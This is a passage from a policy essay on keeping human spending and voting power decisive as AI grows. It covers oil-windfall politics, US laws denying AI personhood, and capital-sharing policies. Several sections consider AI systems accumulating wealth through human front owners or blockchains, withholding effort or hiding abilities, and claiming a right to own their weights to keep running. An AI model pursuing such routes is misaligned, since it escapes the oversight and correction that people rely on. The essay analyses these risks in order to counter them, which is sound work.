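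*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) has the most useful result for AI. It uses changes in the prices of countries' main export commodities to study the effects of windfalls on democracies and autocracies separately. Windfalls had no significant effect on democracies, but they made autocracies more autocratic, mainly where rulers weren't yet firmly entrenched. So resource income seems to help rulers avoid accountability where accountability is already weak, but there is little evidence that it destroys established democracies.

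### What Norway shows

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and has let all adult men and women vote since 1913. When companies found its first major oil field in 1969, it already had competitive elections, independent courts and a capable civil service, and voters could punish a government that wasted the oil money. The state saves its oil revenue in a fund that invests abroad, and a guideline limits annual withdrawals to about 3% of the fund's value. Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world.

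But the Norwegian state never stopped needing its people. Their high taxes, together with other ordinary revenue, still cover most of the budget, and most of the economy outside the oil industry depends on their work. The state also conscripts both men and women. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can absorb a windfall if its institutions are already in place, but it doesn't show what would happen if the state could do without its people.

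Qatar is closer to that case, because its government can fund itself from gas sales and hire foreigners to do the work. Its citizens receive generous benefits but have little formal power. In 2021 they elected most members of an advisory council for the first time, and in 2024 they approved a constitutional change that ended those elections. Qatar was never a democracy, though, so we can't learn from it how a democracy would decline.

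### How much of the comparison carries over?

Most of the countries where oil seems to have done political damage had weak institutions when the money arrived. Today's democracies are better placed, because many of the countries where AI income is likely to appear first already have elections and courts. The measured effects of oil are also too modest to suggest that voting would collapse as soon as most tax revenue came from AI.

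The size of the change favours the pessimists. Oil can replace tax revenue, but a state with oil still needs people to drill, teach and guard the government. AI might eventually do all three jobs that Kulveit and colleagues think made states respond to their citizens, and no country in these studies has experienced that. It would be a mistake to extend Ross's or Tsui's estimates so far beyond their data, whether to support the pessimists or to rebut them.

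AI income could also spread more or less widely than oil income. If Andersen and Ross are right, the greatest worry is a government that collects most of the money directly. A government that depends on a few AI companies for its revenue might instead listen to those companies, much as a mining town listens to the mine's owner.

### Who informs the voters?

Unlike oil, AI can also talk to voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions in the chat records that researchers examined were about facts, such as the date of an election, rather than whom to support. Chatbots correctly answered about 92% to 95% of questions about how, when and where to vote, but did worse in Spanish.

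The 8% figure understates people's exposure to AI. In a survey Huang cites, nearly four in ten US voters got election information from AI summaries in search results, and only about half of those voters knew AI had written the summaries.

AI can also change opinions when someone instructs it to. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around ten points. The participants had agreed to these conversations, whereas most people would ignore the chatbot in a campaign.

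If both parties use persuasive AI, much of the effect may cancel out. That is less likely when the issue is how strictly to regulate AI, because developers share an interest in the answer. If every popular assistant leaned slightly towards lighter rules, voters would have no rival assistant to correct the bias. None of these studies shows that this is happening. If it did happen, AI systems could influence the selection pressure on themselves, like the machines in the earlier example whose software lowered their own readings.

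### Keeping the vote and losing its force

A country could keep holding fair elections that no longer affected which AI systems spread. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still officially make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Turnout could stay high even then, so it would be a poor measure of voters' power. A better measure would be how often developers withdraw or change a system because of a law that voters wanted.

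Voters keep their influence over AI most easily when officials can see whether anyone is breaking the rules. Edgewater's ban should be easy to enforce, because a data centre needs land, power lines and months of construction. A rule against deceptive agents is much harder to enforce, because inspectors would probably need AI to check millions of conversations. That would bring the risk of shared errors that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

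Voters' power also depends on whether people would help a government defy them. A president who ignored an election result today would need thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to go along, and many might refuse. If machines did those jobs, the result would stand only if the machines followed the law over the president's orders. Voters could insist on that now, while governments still need people to carry out their orders.

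## Which laws and policies could keep human demand decisive?

Voters who want to protect human demand could change who may own capital, how much people can spend, or which uses of AI are most profitable. US states have started with ownership by passing laws to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons.

### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anything with its own legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property and the duty to pay for damage. Companies, cities and ships can be legal persons, but US law doesn't treat AI systems as persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way, and four where the bills became law.

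Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. It denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but lets companies keep theirs. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts how the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's law (Utah Code, *Legal Personhood*, 2024) bars courts, the state legislature and local governments from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The ban covers legal obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court can't make an AI system itself pay for damage.

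The other two laws are weaker because they only define "person". A definition guides how judges read existing statutes, whereas Utah's law also limits what judges can decide. North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations, but Liebman notes that legislators replaced the ban with a general definition. Tennessee's law, which passed in April 2026, clarifies that "person" in the state's statutes doesn't include AI, software or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

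Since AI systems have no such rights, these laws change little for now. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. A legislature can repeal its own statutes, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates its objection that these laws close the question permanently.

More bills to deny AI legal personhood are likely. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, though it didn't become law. In Kentucky, a Democratic legislator is introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

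The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* lists as still in a House committee. It has four main rules about property and responsibility:

- An AI system can't be an officer, director or manager of a company.
- It can't own property, including bank accounts and digital assets.
- Anything it generates or manages belongs to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
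- Its owner or user is responsible for any harm it causes, while its developer is liable mainly for defects.

The rule about who owns an AI system's earnings could cause disputes. If a shop runs an agent that one company built on another company's model, all three could each claim to be the responsible person. The liability rule could improve targeting, because it makes customers care about harm to others. An influencer who profits from an AI's exaggerated posts currently has no reason to replace the AI, but she would have one if the people harmed by those posts could make her pay compensation.

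### Could AI own things through a human front?

An AI system that can't own a server could still run a company that owns one. According to AI Frontiers, the existing laws don't address whether a non-person can run a company. Ohio's bill would address this, and Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, already requires directors to be human. But an AI system could still run a company in practice if the human directors sign whatever it gives them.

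Bans on AI property could keep human ownership at 100% on paper while *q*, the human share of demand, fell. Suppose an AI-run company makes a profit of $10 million a year. It pays a man $50,000 to be its legal owner, and the AI decides how to use the rest. The man legally owns the whole company but decides how to use only 0.5% of the profit. Growiec and colleagues call such owners "puppets".

This could also happen without any plan to evade the law. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that the line between managing someone else's property and owning property can quickly disappear in practice. An owner who never looks at the accounts gives an AI manager nearly as much freedom as a paid front does.

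The bans still give the human front some power, because the AI system couldn't sue him if he kept the whole $10 million, and the law would be on his side. To protect its wealth, an AI system would have to spread it among many fronts or hold it in a form that doesn't depend on courts. A blockchain, for example, transfers money for anyone who has the right digital key, regardless of who owns it under Ohio law.

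Ohio's bill would let courts hold those behind a shell company liable if someone had deliberately underfunded it or used it to hide responsibility for harm. This would help victims get paid. But the rule wouldn't apply to a company that paid its debts and harmed nobody, even if people spent little or none of its profit.

*How to Count AIs* recommends making AI-run companies legal and easy to trace. Each "A-corp" would need identifiable human owners and a secure digital certificate on every contract or payment. Courts could then fine the company for harm it caused, or hold its owners responsible if they could reasonably have prevented it. The paper predicts that badly run A-corps will lose their money and go out of business, leaving ones that guard their resources and respond sensibly to fines. But the same process could favour A-corps that pay their owners as little as possible and reinvest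 the rest.

A law to protect *q* would have to track where the money goes, not just who holds legal title. It could require AI-run companies to pay out most of their profits every year unless their owners voted to reinvest them. A front could still hand the money back, but he would first have $10 million in his own account and could choose to keep it.

### The case for letting AI own property

The best-known argument for AI property rights is that they would make humans safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) use game theory to argue that people and advanced AI systems with different goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to destroy or permanently disempower the other, whatever the other did, although both would be better off with peace. A law against needlessly harming AI would do little to change this. But if AI systems could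 own property, make contracts and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades over a long time, and both would lose the gains from trade in a conflict. *Beyond Control* gives the example of an AI system that trades a cancer cure for computing power.

Trade could keep the peace if AI systems expected to gain more from it than from seizing people's resources. Suppose that seizure would gain a system 10 units once, while trade with people earns it 2 units a year. Trade is then the better choice if the system plans more than five years ahead. If trade earned only 0.02 units a year, the system would have to plan more than 500 years ahead. In theory, both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the gain might be tiny compared with the value of the land and energy that people use. Property rights would therefore make peace most attractive while AI still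 needed a lot from people, and that need might not last.

If AI systems owned property, courts could also penalize them by taking money or computing power they needed for their goals, whereas fining an agent that owns nothing achieves little. AI Frontiers notes that such penalties would work even if the agents weren't conscious, just as companies respond to fines.

Courts might get this benefit without letting AI systems keep profits. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a lawsuit against the ship itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a similar status for AI systems without an owner, such as one that keeps running for years after its owner dies. A court could then seize the system's servers and funds to pay people the system has harmed.

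Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AI would also improve economic outcomes, and that AI workers might speed up progress as much as a new Industrial Revolution. Whether these gains require rights depends on how obedient the AI workers are. If an AI system already works as hard as it can for its human owner, paying it adds nothing to output and lowers *q*. Payment could raise output if the system would otherwise hold back effort or hide its abilities. So the economic case for AI property is strongest if developers fail to make AI loyal, which is also when AI-owned wealth would be most dangerous.

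There is also a moral case for letting AI systems own property. If scientists copied a woman's mind onto a computer, and the copy thought and felt as she did, it would be hard to justify denying the copy property just because it ran on silicon. If other AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, the same argument could apply to them, and a policy of keeping *q* high would put people's wishes ahead of theirs. Anthropic describes the moral status of its model as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review.

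But AI systems can multiply much faster than people. If every copy could own property and perhaps eventually vote, whoever made the most copies would gain the most influence. Legislators could instead protect AI systems from cruelty without letting them own anything, as they already do for animals.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes much stronger rights, including an unalienable right for an AI system to own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. Such a right would remove much of the selection pressure that people exert today, because an AI system that nobody wanted could keep running indefinitely. In the first section's example, an expansion-oriented agent with enough income from its own assets was not displaced even when every customer was human.

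A narrower right might be safer. AI-owned wealth becomes dominant by compounding, so a law could let AI systems earn and spend a little but not invest. If they received 2% of all income and had to spend it within the year, their spending on their own account would stay at 2%. The law would also have to forbid them to buy extra copies of themselves or hardware, since those are investments too. AI Frontiers similarly suggests that targeted bans, such as keeping AI out of the stock market, would better address the risk of AI accumulating power than a general ban on AI personhood.

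### Giving everyone a share of capital income

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI property wouldn't help people who own no capital and can't earn a wage. Growiec and colleagues survey policies that would give them money to spend:

- **Universal basic income** is a regular, equal payment to everyone. Its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it.
- **Universal basic capital** gives everyone the right to an equal share of the income from capital. In one version, large companies would have to transfer part of their stock to a public fund that everyone owned equally.
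- **Permits for computing hardware and robots** would limit how many machines companies could build. The government would auction the permits and share the revenue equally.

The survey favours policies tied to physical capital, because income would shift there. Once AI can do all cognitive work, software becomes plentiful while chips and robots stay scarce (see the section on AI-owned capital). Suppose a government taxes income from AI software at 20%. When software earns 30% of national income, the tax raises 6% of national income, but this drops to 0.4% if software's share falls to 2%. If physical capital then earned nearly all the rest, a 20% tax on income from it would raise almost 20% of national income.

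Payments also have to grow with the economy. If a basic income stayed at $1,000 a month while the economy grew 20% a year, its share of the economy would fall to about a sixth of its original level after ten years. Universal basic capital avoids this because people's payments rise automatically with capital income. A basic income can do the same if the law links it to capital income, though Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against the link.

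The law would have to bar people from selling their universal basic capital. Otherwise those who needed cash would sell to richer people or to AI systems, and ownership would concentrate again. If the public fund held 20% of every company and nobody could dilute its stake, people would receive at least 20% of corporate profits even if AI systems owned the rest.

Permits would give the public much of the gain from cheaper machines. Suppose a robot will earn $100,000 over its life and costs $60,000 to build and run. Companies competing for a limited number of permits would bid nearly $40,000 for each one. If the cost fell to $20,000, they would bid nearly $80,000, so most of the savings would go to the public. The government would collect this money before anyone built the robot, so companies would have less opportunity to hide it than under a tax on profits. Permits would also keep AI dependent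 on people, because an AI system would need a government's permission to get more hardware.

A tax on consumption works well while people do most of the consuming, and it doesn't discourage investment. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Lockwood that gives it a leading role during the transition to full automation. But an AI system that used all its income to build more machines would pay almost no consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think governments would need to tax capital directly if AI absorbed much of what the economy produced.

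Growiec and colleagues judge these policies mainly by inequality among people, which is different from the human share of demand. In their model, inequality can fall as AI systems take over capital, because the rich lose their investments and people's incomes become more alike. If people own all the capital, sharing its income equally doesn't change *q*. Equal sharing would still matter a great deal, because developers would compete to serve everyone and not just a few rich owners. But raising *q* requires taking money from AI-owned capital.

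### How large would the transfer have to be?

Suppose that people and AI systems each own $50 trillion and earn 8% a year. AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend 5% of their wealth each year, so AI-owned wealth grows five percentage points faster. After a year, AI systems have $54 trillion and people have $51.5 trillion. A government could keep the shares equal, at $52.75 trillion each, by moving $1.25 trillion from AI systems to people. That is 2.5% of what the AI systems owned at the start of the year.

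More generally, the transfer that keeps the shares constant is

*t* = *d* × *s*

where *t* is the fraction of AI-owned wealth the government takes each year, *d* is the gap in growth rates, and *s* is the human share of wealth. The table uses the same five-point gap.

| Human share of wealth to maintain | Transfer, as a share of AI-owned wealth | As a share of AI systems' income | As a share of all wealth |
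|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.95% | 62% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 31% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 1% | 12.5% | 0.8% |

Keeping people's share at 99% takes a high tax rate but very little money, because AI systems own little. Keeping it at 50% takes a lower rate but 25 times as much money relative to all wealth. The total cost is therefore smallest if governments act early, although AI owners would face a higher tax rate.

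A fixed transfer rate would also be self-correcting. At 2.5% a year, the human share would move toward 50% whether it started at 99% or 10%. But if the growth gap widened to 20 points, the same rate would keep the human share at only 12.5%.

These figures assume that people save the transfer. If they spent it all, their wealth would grow no faster, and the transfer would have to slow the growth of AI-owned wealth by the full five percentage points. That would require transferring 5% of AI-owned wealth a year, or about 62% of AI systems' income, whatever the human share. Universal basic capital has an advantage here because people can spend the income but can't sell the capital.

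A tax on AI-owned wealth also conflicts with a ban on AI ownership. If the law treats every AI-run company as human property, there will be no AI-owned wealth to tax. Governments could avoid this by taxing all capital and paying the revenue to people. People as a group would get their own taxes back, so only AI systems would lose money on balance.

### Investment and tax competition

Economists usually object that capital taxes discourage investment, which leaves less income to share. An owner who wants to expand as fast as possible may not reduce her saving when her return falls, but the tax still leaves her less to invest. Taxes on land avoid this problem because nobody can respond by making less land. But so little of today's income comes from natural resources that these taxes couldn't replace wages any time soon.

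Universal basic capital could avoid repeated taxes if companies transferred shares to a public fund only once. This works only if investors believe the transfer won't be repeated. If they expect another whenever the fund needs money, they will invest less, as they would under a tax.

Tax competition is a bigger problem. If capital earns 10% everywhere, an investor keeps 7% in a country that taxes the return at 30% and 9% in one that taxes it at 10%. Data centres can't move quickly, but companies can choose where to build the next one. Growiec and colleagues conclude that capital taxes and basic income would often require international cooperation.

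Even a small tax haven could eventually undermine the transfer. In the earlier example, taxed AI-owned wealth grows 5.5% a year and untaxed wealth grows 8%. If a tenth of AI-owned wealth starts in a haven and nothing else moves there, the haven holds half of all AI-owned wealth after about 94 years.

One proposal in the survey would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in the country, not on where they keep their machines. A company then couldn't avoid contributing by moving its servers while still selling there. This is a good solution while people are the main customers, but if AI-run companies came to sell mostly to one another, they could leave the country's market and lose little. A sales-based contribution would therefore be easiest to enforce while *q* was still high.

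### Taxing activity detached from people

Edelman and colleagues suggest higher taxes on economic activity that does little for people. They distinguish "human-detached" activity, such as zero-sum financial speculation, from "human-antagonistic" activity, such as addictive products and manipulative social media. People pay for much of this activity today, so the tax would depend on how money is used, regardless of who owns it. It could apply to an owner who pays AI agents to accumulate capital for its own sake. A ban on AI property or a transfer from AI-owned wealth would not reach that owner.

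How the government uses the revenue would matter more than the tax itself. In the first section's example, the human-serving agent needed *q* to be at least 20% to keep up with its expansion-oriented rival. Suppose *q* is 10%. If the government removed the revenue from the market, a tax on all other spending would have to be about 56% for the two agents to earn the same. If it gave the revenue to people to spend, a tax of about 11% would be enough, because *q* would rise to 20%.

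Deciding which activity is detached from human demand is difficult. A new data centre might be used to design drugs in the morning and run trading bots in the afternoon. Most sales between companies also come from derived demand, so a purchase that looks detached may be a step toward something a person wants.

A value-added tax shows how a government might follow a chain of purchases. Businesses reclaim the tax they pay on supplies, so consumers end up bearing it. A group of AI-run companies that sold only to one another would owe no net tax. A tax on detached activity could reverse this by charging companies for every purchase and refunding them when a product reached a person. In the weekend trip example, every company in the chain would get its money back once the woman had her trip, while an agent that bought extra copies of itself would not. Companies would have to wait for their refunds,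 which would make long-term projects more expensive, and some might pay people to pose as customers.

### Paying for benefits that someone has measured

Extra spending power helps little if people spend it on AI that flatters them. To address this, Edelman and colleagues propose AI "market intermediaries" that would each represent thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved those consumers' lives, judged by the consumers' own values. A fitness company, for instance, would earn money when its members stayed healthy rather than from memberships they forgot to cancel.

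An intermediary with many customers can detect effects that individual customers can't. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic assistant ended up 0.19 points less satisfied with their social lives on a seven-point scale, a difference no single user would notice. If satisfaction typically varies by about a point between people, an intermediary that randomly assigned about 440 customers to each of two assistants would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. It could then pay more for the better assistant.

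Suppliers would then have a reason to manipulate the measurements. A company paid according to its users' reported happiness could train its assistant to make them sound happier in surveys. Edelman and colleagues say any measure of flourishing would have to resist this, and they list other unsolved problems, such as who bears the risk when a benefit takes years to appear. An intermediary could protect itself by measuring outcomes that suppliers can't easily influence, such as exam results for a tutoring program, and by holding back part of the payment until those results arrive. Whoever does the measuring would also have to be independent of the suppliers, since an intermediary that took commissions from suppliers could end up serving them instead of its customers.

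Purchase commitments would use the same measurements to reward AI that doesn't exist yet. People could promise money now for a specific result, such as a cheap treatment for dementia, and pay whichever developer achieved it. Because people still own nearly everything, they could put the money in a trust before their share falls. A trust with $1 trillion that earned 8% a year and paid out 3% of its value could spend $30 billion in the first year, and that amount would double about every 14 years. The wealth of AI owners who reinvested everything would still grow faster, but developers would have a large and growing financial incentive to achieve the results the trust pays for.

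The donors behind the pneumococcal vaccine could specify what they wanted because scientists already knew roughly how to make it. The founders of a trust meant to last for decades couldn't describe most of the useful things AI might invent. Its trustees would need the power to add new goals, which would give future people, or whoever controlled the trustees, a say in what counts as a benefit.

### Which policies survive competition between countries?

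The policies differ in what they protect and in how much they depend on other countries. This table compares them, assuming that each works roughly as intended.

| Policy | Effect on *q* | Effect on targeting | Keeps AI dependent on people? | If other countries don't join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI property | Protects it unless AI uses human fronts | Little | Partly, because AI needs a human owner | AI-run companies register elsewhere |
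| Liability for owners and users | Little | Better where victims can trace the harm | Partly | Still works against people and assets within the country |
| Universal basic capital, or income from capital taxes | Raises it if AI-owned capital contributes | Little | No | New investment moves abroad |
| Hardware permits | Raises it if AI buyers pay and people get the revenue | Little, unless permits have conditions | Yes | New data centres move abroad |
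| Tax on detached activity | Raises it if AI buyers pay and people get the revenue | Better if officials classify activity well | No | Detached activity moves abroad |
| Purchase commitments | Protects the money set aside | Better for goals people can specify | No | Still works |
| Payment for measured benefit | None | Better if suppliers can't manipulate the measurements | No | Still works |

The policies that raise *q* the most are the hardest for one country to introduce alone. Policies that work in a single country mostly improve targeting, so they are worth starting now, while *q* is close to 1. They can't replace lost spending power, though, because an intermediary with no money has nothing to offer a supplier.

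Bans on AIs owning property could fail even within the United States. A company can choose which state to register in, and other states generally accept that state's rules about who runs it. If one state allowed AI directors to attract registration fees, Ohio's ban might do little more than lead companies to register there instead. A federal law would prevent this within the country, but companies could still register abroad, and they would have more reason to if AI-run companies were more profitable than human-run ones.

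Hardware permits may be the easiest of the ambitious policies to enforce internationally. A large data centre is visible and uses as much electricity as a town, so it is harder to hide than wealth, which can cross a border in seconds. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the governments that oversee those companies could block sales to countries that ignored the limits. Growiec and colleagues describe a version called "Plan A", in which countries agree to cap their production of robots and computing hardware and confine AI-run industry to closely monitored zones.

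Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate, because each country would want the others to stop building first. It would also depend on chip production staying concentrated, because once robots could build chip factories anywhere, a country outside the agreement could make its own chips.
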